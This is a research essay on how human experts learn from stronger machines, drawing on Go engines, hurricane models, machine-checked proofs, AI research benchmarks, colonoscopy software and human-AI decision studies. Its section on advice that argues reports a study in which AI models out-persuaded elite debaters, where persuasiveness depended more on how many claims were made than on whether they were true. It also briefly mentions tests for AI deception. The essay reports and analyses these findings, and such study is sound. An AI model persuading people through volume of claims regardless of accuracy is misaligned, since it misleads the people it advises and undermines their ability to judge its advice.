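The result of a Go or chess game is clear, but it comes late. The Korean professional Go games that Shin and colleagues examined lasted 216 moves on average, or 108 for each player, and a loss doesn't show which of the loser's moves were at fault. Computer scientists call this the credit-assignment problem. In chess, many games between strong players end in a draw, which reveals even less.

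Go players get some feedback quickly. A player who misreads a local fight may lose stones within a few moves. But the damage from a badly placed opening stone may not appear for another hundred moves, by which time both players have made other mistakes.

A rough calculation shows how little a professional could learn about openings from results alone. Suppose one opening move gives a one-percentage-point better chance of winning than another, and people have played n games with each. The standard error of the difference between the two winning rates is about

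√(0.5 / n).

For a difference of one percentage point between two moves' win rates to be twice its standard error, each move has to be played in 20,000 games, or 40,000 in total. Even a difference of five points would take 800 games with each move. Choi and colleagues' data contain 24,973 major games from five years, and the average professional played in about 40 of them. Professionals also analysed positions together, but then they were checking one human opinion against another.

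Results are much better evidence about players than about moves, because a result reflects everything a player did in the game. If two players are equally strong, a given one of them has about a one in 1,000 chance of winning ten games in a row. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol was less conclusive, since a program only as strong as Lee would have won at least four of the five games 19% of the time. But the following winter AlphaGo won every game it played online against leading professionals, a run much longer than ten.

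Go professionals first learned from public results that engines were stronger than people, and then got feedback from the engines on individual moves.

Imagine a Go professional who plays Black and loses after 216 moves. On move 131 Black attacked a white group, but the attack failed and several black stones died. Black leaves convinced that the attack lost the game. That evening an engine gives the following figures, which I invented for this example.

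| Black's move | Win rate after the engine's choice | Win rate after Black's move | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23, a quiet move on the side | 50% | 43% | 7 |
| 97, a defensive move in the corner | 46% | 22% | 24 |
| 131, the failed attack | 20% | 18% | 2 |

By move 131 Black was already losing badly, so the attack was a reasonable gamble. The serious mistake was the defensive move, which came 119 moves before the end and lost no stones. The result accurately reflected the play, but without the engine Black might have drawn the wrong lesson from it, resolving to attack less and continuing to defend corners that were already safe.

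Black has no independent proof that move 97 lost 24 points. The figure is credible because engines beat even the best human players, but a superhuman engine can still be wrong. KataGo, for example, misjudged encircled groups.

Prompt feedback on every move was not enough to improve every part of the game. Engines evaluate middle-game moves as readily as opening moves, but the Korean professionals' play did not improve beyond their first 50 moves of a game. Cerioli and colleagues found that in balanced positions, professionals' error rate still rises steadily through the late middle game, while the rate for tournament engines seems to stay low. They suggest that limits on human memory and attention make it hard to manage several unsettled areas at once. Middle-game lessons are also harder to reuse because the same fights rarely recur.

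### Which features have evidence behind them

To show that a feature matters, one needs to compare players who had it with otherwise similar players who didn't. If players learned well without it, it isn't necessary. The table gives the closest comparison for each candidate feature.

| Feature | Closest comparison within the games | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The engine is stronger than the player | Crazy Stone did not help Go professionals, and home chess computers helped only players weaker than the machines | Supported |
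| Public results prove that it is stronger | An endgame scholar learned from tables that had never played a match | Useful, but other proof will do |
| The same lesson applies in later games | Openings improved much more than later play | Supported, though the opening differs in other ways |
| Players can test any alternative at once and cheaply | Moves improved more after Leela Zero than after AlphaGo's game records | Speeds learning, probably not necessary |
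| The advice is a number and a line of play, not an argument | None among professionals | A guess |
| The engine and the player have the same goal | None among professionals | Plausible |
| The player must act alone afterwards | Club players learned less when they could see the move before trying to find it | Indirect support |
| Rivals punish those who don't learn | Older professionals lost ground to younger ones | A guess |

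A learner needs some reason to believe that the machine is more reliable than human judgment, and a proof is as good a reason as a match result. A. J. Roycroft could rely on the endgame tables he studied, which had no record of victories, because they were correct by construction. Matches probably spread confidence in the machine faster, since every Go professional could follow Lee's defeat.

Leela Zero let players test alternative moves, which was a large part of what it added to AlphaGo's game records. But the grandmasters whom Schut and colleagues taught with selected AlphaZero puzzles seemed to improve without testing alternatives. Players probably depend much more on being able to check their own moves with an engine when nobody selects examples for them.

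It may have helped that the engines didn't explain their moves. Dishonest human advisers have used plausible explanations to talk chess players into losing moves, and a win rate contains no such explanation. Kahneman and Klein also note that people's confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on how good it is. A fluent explanation could therefore convince a player without improving their judgment.

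However, the club players in the training experiment received explanations with the correct moves, and both groups improved, so players can learn even when the moves are explained. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that models can now explain their reasoning in English, and suggests that this may speed up human learning. Researchers could test the idea by giving two groups of professionals the same engine moves and explaining them to only one group.

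Sharing a goal with the engine matters most when a player can't check its advice. The engine's past success is a reason to accept its next recommendation only if it is still choosing moves to win. Professionals had no reason to doubt that engines were playing to win, so their experience can't show how such doubt would have affected their learning.

Because engines are banned during play, professionals can benefit from them only by learning. The club experiment supports part of the idea that the ban helped them learn, since players learned less when they received help before making their own attempt. But both groups knew they would eventually play without help, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a ban. Correspondence players, who may consult engines throughout their games, would be a better comparison. If their unaided play had improved as much as that of other players who studied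 equally hard, the ban would look less important.

Competition gave professionals a reason to study, but how strong a reason is hard to say. Older players improved less even as they lost more often to younger ones, so the threat of losing was not enough to close the gap between them. The penalty for neglecting openings was also small, about two percentage points in a game against an otherwise equal opponent who had kept up. Amateurs on Lichess have less at stake and seldom analyse their losses, but they differ from professionals in too many other ways for a useful comparison.

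The conditions most likely to be necessary are therefore a machine that is better than the learner, a sound reason to believe that it is, and lessons that apply more than once. A player who can't check the advice also needs the machine's goal to match their own. Instant testing and strong rivals probably have more effect on how fast people learn than on whether they can learn at all.

### Checking the engine or trusting its record

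A player might accept an engine's move after seeing why it works, or because the engine nearly always wins. The first can also happen between people. Kahneman and Klein write that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns other grandmasters could not find on their own, but that the others could recognise that an idea was right "when led through it". Similarly, few people quickly find the word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but everyone can see that "sky" fits.

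A player can follow an engine's main line to understand a move like this when the benefit is large, such as a captured group. The line helps much less when the difference is small, because it ends in a position that the engine scores at, say, 51% instead of 50%, and no person can reliably see that difference on the board. The player would also need tens of thousands of games to confirm it from results.

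Professionals' opening moves improved by less than one percentage point on average. Part of that gain came from avoiding larger mistakes, which players could often have checked for themselves. For the many small corrections, they must have relied mostly on the engine's track record.

The early 3-3 invasion also suggests that professionals would try a move based on game records alone. At least one played it when most of what players knew about the move came from AlphaGo's games. An earlier generation had similarly trusted Go Seigen's judgment of an opening.

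A professional might try a move because they trusted the engine, but they had to understand the move to use it well. This may be why the top players adopted the new corner patterns most. A player who has worked through the alternatives beforehand is best protected against an opponent who leaves the main line.

Relying on the record was reasonable by Kahneman and Klein's standard. They advise people to judge an expert by the validity of the environment and the expert's history of learning in it, and to give little weight to the expert's confidence. KataGo learned by playing huge numbers of games under fixed rules, and the result of each game corrected it. Given that history, a professional's strong feeling that KataGo is wrong is poor evidence that it is, unless engines have misjudged similar positions before.

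## Where outside games can experts check a machine's advice quickly?

Hurricane forecasters, mathematicians and AI researchers can find out fairly quickly whether a machine was right. A storm's actual path tests a forecast within days, a computer program can check a proof, and researchers can score a newly trained AI model on data it has never seen. Machines now match or beat experts at part of the work in each field. These fields share several of the conditions that helped Go professionals learn, but their experts rarely have to work without the machine afterwards. There is little evidence so far that their unaided skill has improved.

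| | Hurricane paths | Proofs | AI experiments with a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the machine better than experts? | Yes, on average | Yes, on many open problems | Yes, on one set of eight tasks |
| Why believe it? | Two seasons of scored forecasts | A program checks each step | Scores on hidden test data |
| Do lessons apply again? | Partly, since storms differ | Probably, for proof techniques | Unclear |
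| Can experts test alternatives quickly? | No, a storm happens only once | Often | Yes, but each test uses computing time |
| Must experts later work alone? | No | No | No |
| Has unaided skill improved? | Official scores can't show it | Only anecdotes | TasteVal, the study of these tasks, did not test it |

### Hurricane forecasts

Before the US National Hurricane Center issues its official forecast of each storm's path and strength, its forecasters compare many models. Some simulate the atmosphere using physics, others use statistics from past storms, and consensus aids blend several models into one forecast. AI models learn more complicated patterns than the statistical models do, from much larger sets of weather data.

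Staff at the centre and outside partners verified the AI models before forecasters used them, Wallace Hogsett, the centre's science operations officer, said in a National Weather Service interview. He said forecasters began using the models as guidance during the 2025 season as they gained experience with them. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), operational use began in late June 2025, and the centre added Google DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids in 2026.

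Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that AI models predicted storms' paths better than the official forecast at nearly every lead time in 2025. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry gives results up to 6 September 2026 in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). DeepMind's five-day forecasts of a storm's position had an average error up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's. The two predicted storm strength about equally well, and a consensus aid called HCCA predicted it best.

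Forecasters still need to know what each model is good for. In 2025 the European forecasting centre's AI model predicted storms' paths well, but it predicted their strength worse than a forecast based on the averages of past storms. A forecaster who trusts it on paths and ignores it on strength is relying on it selectively, but is judging it by its record rather than by spotting errors in a particular forecast.

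Dan Brown, who heads the centre's operations, told AFP that a model's forecast can swing wildly from one run to the next. Specialists decide which models best capture the storm, blend them, and look at live aircraft and satellite data on its current structure. Lowry adds that the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials plan evacuations around them.

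Forecasters' predicted paths had a larger average error than those of DeepMind's model, so departing from the model seems to have made them less accurate on average. But that average combines departures based on aircraft data with departures made to keep the forecast steady, so one kind could have improved accuracy even if the other reduced it.

Blending can also reduce accuracy once one model is clearly the best. If two unbiased models have typical errors a and b, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, an equal blend has a typical error of

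½ × √(a² + b² + 2ρab).

Suppose two hurricane models have errors of 100 and 130 miles, and a forecaster blends them equally. If the errors are unrelated, the blend's error is 82 miles, smaller than either model's. If their correlation is 0.8, the blend's error is 109 miles, and the forecaster would do better with the more accurate model alone. Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October 2026, shows the risk of blending. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first pointed to southeastern Louisiana. An equal blend would have put landfall around Alabama.

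Average error may still miss part of what forecasters contribute. DeepMind's model had the lowest error for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, but its predicted path changed repeatedly before settling on an eastward shift. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre who compiled the scores, thought the official forecast had found the right path sooner and with steadier timing. That could matter more to people waiting for a warning than a smaller average error, though this is one expert's reading of one storm.

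Official hurricane forecasts are improving, but forecasters always make them with models. CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University, reports that the National Hurricane Center's 2025 Atlantic path forecasts beat the 2020–2024 average at every lead time. Better models could explain all of that improvement. For Hurricane Melissa that year, NOAA, the centre's parent agency, found that the official path forecast beat nearly every model and that DeepMind's model was about as good as the official forecast or slightly better. The forecasters could see AI forecasts while they worked, so their success doesn't show what they could have done alone.

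Hurricane forecasters also have far fewer cases to learn from than Go players. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, count 13 tropical storms in the 2025 Atlantic season, five of which became hurricanes. Each storm is forecast many times, but an error in one forecast often carries over to the next. A Go player can check 13 positions in an evening and try a different move in each.

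### Proofs

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. A condition might be "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero.

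Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes an algorithm that beats this limit. Apart from smaller factors, it takes at most

2^(K × n × log log n / √(log n))

steps, where K is a constant. What matters is the number that multiplies n, which has to fall below every fixed c as the puzzle grows. It does, but very slowly. If K is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the number is 1 for 65,536 variables, 0.75 for 2⁶⁴ and 0.5 for 2²⁵⁶, which is more variables than anyone could write down.

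OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The Lean version has a slightly weaker bound, but it still refutes the hypothesis. Fortnow had not verified the proof, but he wrote that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast".

Mathematicians don't have to trust whoever produced a machine-checked proof, because the checker tests only whether the proof is valid. If a machine wrote the proof, the machine's goals don't matter the way they would to a chess player who can't check an engine's recommended move. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means.

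Writing a proof in Lean can also be laborious. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a step that is very complicated to formalise, though Fortnow had left it out of an earlier explanation because it was so obvious. The step is that a computer can combine some simple operations in a reasonable time. Fortnow had chosen the topic because one of OpenAI's other results had no Lean proof, but OpenAI released one before he published the post.

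Within days of the refutation, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. They aimed for clarity rather than the fastest algorithm, and Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's version to anyone who wants to understand the result. Simplifying a proof requires some understanding of which parts are necessary, so these proofs are better evidence of learning than a successful check. They are evidence of unaided skill only if O'Donnell and Kintali worked without AI.

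### Why checking a proof is not learning from it

Checking a proof establishes that its conclusion is true. Someone who has learned from the proof can do something new, such as explain the main idea or apply it to another problem.

The refutation shows the difference. Computer scientists can rewrite many hard problems as 3-SAT, including finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Fortnow explains that the new theorem doesn't imply faster algorithms for all of these problems, because the rewriting can add too many variables. If a problem of size n turns into a puzzle with n² variables, for example, the new algorithm's bound is far above 2ⁿ steps. Someone who knew only that the theorem was true might miss this. Researchers had also used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard. Those arguments have lost their support, but their conclusions may still be true, and the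 Lean check doesn't show which ones are.

As a student, Fortnow had experienced the same gap. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he recalls that in 1985 his adviser, Michael Sipser, asked him to read a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad. He spent many hours on it, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He didn't really understand the result until years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.

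AI has made this problem much larger. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) describes how OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems in one night, and says the field will need a while to process them. Researchers can now also use AI to write papers on important problems without understanding the results. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed their rules for 2027 partly for this reason. In *Explaining the New Policies*, they worry that such authors could not answer basic questions about their results or say what to study next.

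The STOC committee allows authors and reviewers to use AI but limits each author to five submissions, publishes every paper and names its authors. Submissions still rose from about 800 at each of the previous two conferences to 1,665 on the latest public list, more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee expected.

Authors must also record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, they may use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author has to give the talk, and it should reflect the authors' own understanding. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The talk comes closer than a correct proof to testing what the authors have learned, though they can rehearse it and don't have to solve a new problem.

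Some experts have made the effort to learn a machine's proof. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, describes how his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, studied OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. She worked through it with three other specialists and the AI model GPT-6 Astra, then taught it at a whiteboard, so she must have learned a good deal. To find out whether such study makes mathematicians better on their own, researchers would have to give them related problems without AI and compare their results with those of colleagues who had not studied the proof.

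### AI research with a score

Research is harder to judge than a proof because nobody knows the best possible result or which experiments would lead to it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoided this difficulty by scoring what the experiments produced. It set eight open-ended AI research tasks and gave each participant 40 hours on one powerful chip. An example task from outside the test set asks the researcher to choose 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from about 5 billion in nine languages. The score is how well a small model trained on that text predicts unseen text.

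The researcher, whether a person or an AI model, only designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so programming skill could not decide the outcome. Researchers saw their scores on one set of data, but the final score came from a hidden set, which made it harder to win by fitting the quirks of the visible data.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the AI models with the best human attempt. Their main measure is

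expert's computing time to reach a score / model's computing time to reach it,

where the score is the final one of whichever did worse. If an expert needed all 40 hours and a model got there in 20, the ratio is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average ratio of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its final results were only about 14% better than the experts', measured from a simple starting solution, so its main advantage was speed.

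A score, like the result of a chess match, can show which side is better without anyone judging individual choices. Where no such score exists, researchers may have to measure a model by how often it agrees with experts, as *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did with research proposals. That measure can't show that a model's judgment is better than the experts'.

A clear score also seems to help the models do the tasks. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the visible scores from two models, and the ratio fell by roughly half for both. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts never tried the tasks with the scoring hidden.

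The strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, which also beat the experts on average, rarely repeated an experiment to check for luck. An expert who wanted to learn from the models might therefore copy their choice of experiments but not their way of reading the results.

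The study does not show whether experts could learn this way. Jaffe and Sherburn barred the experts from using AI to design or interpret experiments, and did not have them study a model's work and then try again. Jaffe and Sherburn also keep the tasks secret so that future models can't train on them, so other researchers can't study the winning experiments as Go players studied AlphaGo's games.

A follow-up study could show half of the experts how a model handled some of the tasks, then have everyone attempt different tasks without AI. The experts' attempts cost an average of $9,123 each, mostly in salary, so one more attempt by each of the 24 would cost about $219,000. The study still might not give a clear answer, because the models' advantage varied greatly from task to task.

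## What happens where results come late or are disputed?

Doctors may wait years to find out whether a machine's advice was right, and people who judge research proposals may never find out. Both usually have to decide with the advice in front of them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, on such decisions and other work that people and AI did together. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

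### Worse than the better of the two

The combination usually beat people working alone, but it did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues measured the difference as

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). A small part of that shortfall could be chance, because luck often raises the better of two measured scores. Adding the AI improved performance where people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding a person reduced it where the AI was better (g = −0.54).

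In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. They illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier study that had the same set-up and AI accuracy.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
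| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Some arithmetic supports their explanation. Suppose people adopt the AI's answer in a fraction f of their disagreements, whether or not it is right. Their accuracy is then

(1 − f) × person alone + f × AI alone.

For the hotel reviews, f = 0.78 gives exactly 69%, so people could have got this result without any ability to tell good advice from bad. With the birds, the formula cannot give more than 81%, so to reach 90%, people had to rely on the AI selectively. Some of them had seen descriptions of how accurate the AI was on each type of case, which may have helped.

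People who overrule an AI improve on it only if they are right more often than the AI in those cases. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice. Participants were not told whether their answers were right, although the researchers knew. They therefore had little chance to learn when to overrule the AI.

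Newer AI systems have not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though other features of those experiments could be the reason.

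### Doctors who had help during the task

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. If the doctor misses one, nobody may know until a later examination finds it or the patient develops cancer years afterwards. Many adenomas never become cancer, so some misses are never discovered.

In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies, and used it on some days but not others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared the three months before the software's introduction with the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

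| Examinations | Number | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate in examinations without AI fell by six percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. No doctor could have noticed this from their own results, because they averaged only about 42 unaided examinations before and 34 after. Each doctor would have needed about 420 in each period for a fall of that size to be twice its standard error.

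It is much less certain that the doctors lost skill than that their detection rate fell. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. This objection is weaker than it looks, because their total workload may have risen much less. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity for the diagnostic examinations that the study counted.

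However, the suspension could have changed which patients came in. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers detection, but more of them were men, which raises it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma fell by 31%. But they did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred.

The result for examinations with AI also raises doubts. An earlier trial of the same software found that it increased detection by about a fifth, which would have raised the clinics' detection rate from 28.4% to about 34%. With the software, the clinics reached only 25.3%. Either something else, such as a change in patients, lowered detection on all days, or the doctors had begun to look less carefully even when the software was on.

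Much of the fall came from five women, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the fourteen men dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. Unusually high rates tend to fall back by chance, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could explain the large declines at the clinics that started with the highest rates. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, though these were rare.

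Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that their habits may have changed instead. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors with a reliable tool may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, takes the opposite view of the software's effect on doctors.

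If the decline was real, the timing of the help could explain why doctors got worse while Go professionals got better. The software marked growths while the doctors were still searching, so they could wait for a mark. Go players had to choose a move in the game and saw the engine's choice only afterwards. On the doctors' days without AI, the software was off and could not show them what they had missed. Help before an attempt also reduced learning in the training experiment with club chess players, but those players still improved, so early help alone doesn't explain a decline.

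### When experts are the yardstick

A missed adenoma is a fact even if nobody discovers it, but whether one research proposal is better than another may depend on what the reader values. Baig and colleagues had an AI model write 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four reading each proposal. At first, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

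The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs of proposals. Other researchers agreed with the confident one on an estimated 77% of them, while the best AI model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60%.

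A score of 60% shows that the model predicts these researchers' preferences poorly. It doesn't show how good the model's judgment is, because a better judge would disagree with the researchers when they were wrong. As an invented example, suppose one expert's choices serve as the answer key for 100 pairs of proposals. In 30 pairs, a mistaken belief shared by all the experts leads them to pick the worse proposal. In the other 70, each expert independently picks the better one 80% of the time. A judge who always picked the better proposal would score only about 56%.

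| Judge | Matches in the 30 pairs | Matches in the 70 pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 30 | 48 | 78% |
| A perfect judge | 0 | 56 | 56% |
| A judge with the experts' mistaken belief but no other faults | 30 | 56 | 86% |

The definitive result arrives only at the end. Even a model that scored above 77% would only have shown that it predicts experts better than they predict each other. AlphaGo would have had the same problem if professionals had graded its moves instead of playing against it, because they would have marked the early 3-3 invasion as a mistake.

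None of this suggests that today's models are better than the researchers. When Baig and colleagues showed them the same two proposals in the opposite order, some changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Inconsistency like this is a fault that can be detected without knowing the right answer, though a judge can be consistent and still be bad.

Researchers have tried judging ideas by what happened later. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI models' proposals with the papers that a field went on to publish. This avoids relying on any one expert's opinion but still relies on the field's, and a field can neglect a good idea. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) used a similar score to train a model. Experienced graduate students then compared the model's proposals with ones derived from published papers. Three students judged each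 pair, and all three agreed only 5 to 12% of the time. If they had chosen at random between the two proposals and a tie, they would have agreed 11% of the time.

Some safety research can be scored. Anthropic points to public tests for failures such as deception, which show whether a new training method reduces them. These tests can rank methods for a problem somebody has already chosen and measured, but they don't help a researcher decide which problem to work on.

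### Advice that argues

An adviser can persuade people even where nobody scores its answers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people argue for British policy positions in live text chats. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI raised listeners' agreement by 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. In a separate test, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers increased it by about 7 pence.

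Persuaders' success depended more on how much they claimed than on whether the claims were true. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. A persuader's share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The listeners were online survey participants, and specialists would probably have caught more of the errors.

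Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the debaters could learn from the AI, as Go players had learned from engines. Forty-three of them spent eight hours with a tool that showed how far each of their conversations had shifted the listener and what the AI would have said at any point. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). Eight hours is very little compared with the years that professionals have spent with engines. The AI's advantage was also hard to copy because it wrote almost 300 words at a time with hardly any delay. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, the coached debaters matched it.

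A Go player who doubts an engine's move can quickly test it by playing the reply that worries them and looking at the win rate. An expert who receives an argument instead of a move has no such test and has to check each claim separately. In a typical 14-minute chat, the AI made about 37 claims, which would take about an hour and a quarter to check at two minutes each. Even if all of them are true, the AI may have left out the fact that matters most. Players of deception chess also accepted bad arguments, but those were about positions that an engine could have settled.

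The expert also lacks a track record like an engine's victories, which show that it chooses good moves. An adviser's success at persuading people shows only that they believed it.

### Substitutes for a quick result

Some evidence supports practice on cases with known answers. Ten of the 74 papers that Berger and colleagues re-examined included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. When people worked with AI, the average effect size (g) relative to the better of the person or the AI alone was 0.12 with such feedback and −0.17 without it, although neither figure clearly differed from zero. The difference was larger where the AI explained its advice, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. This makes sense if an explanation helps people only when they can find out whether it was sound. But none of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback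 or not, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

A clinic could show doctors colonoscopy recordings in which a second examination had found growths that the first missed. The doctors would mark the growths on their own, then see the software's marks and the confirmed answer, much as a Go player reviews a game. The method needs answers that don't come from other experts' opinions, and cases with a settled answer may be easier than the rest.

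Van de Sande and colleagues propose having doctors regularly work with the AI switched off, and checking their performance separately with and without it. They cite no trial of either proposal. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors were already doing 47% of their examinations without it, and their detection rate in those examinations still fell. If they did lose skill, doing that much work unaided was not enough to prevent it. Separate checks revealed the fall, but only when Budzyń and colleagues pooled 19 doctors' results.

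With scored forecasts, researchers would make predictions that can be checked by a set date instead of giving general opinions. Before an experiment begins, for example, each researcher could state the probability that a safety method will still work on a larger model, then score that forecast when the result comes in. This could settle some of the disputes that Baig and colleagues recorded. In 23% of them, the researchers mainly disagreed about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. In another 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality, which forecasts can't resolve. Hurricane forecasters already score every prediction and use the scores to decide which model to trust for a storm's path. Their experience is evidence that scoring helps people choose which advice to trust, but it doesn't show that scoring improves their own judgment.

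A record of overrides would show experts whether they gain anything by rejecting a machine's advice. In the study of ear diagnoses, such a count shows that the three professors lost at least as many correct answers as they gained by overruling the model. But they didn't get to use the count, so the study can't show whether it would have changed their later decisions.

One expert would learn slowly this way. If either the expert or the machine is right in each dispute, it takes about 100 overrides with confirmed answers to distinguish an expert who is right 40% of the time from one who is right 50% of the time. In colonoscopy, the most important answers would also be missing, because a doctor who dismisses a mark on the screen removes no tissue for the laboratory to test. Taking tissue from a random share of the dismissed spots would supply those answers, but patients would undergo extra procedures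 just to complete the record.
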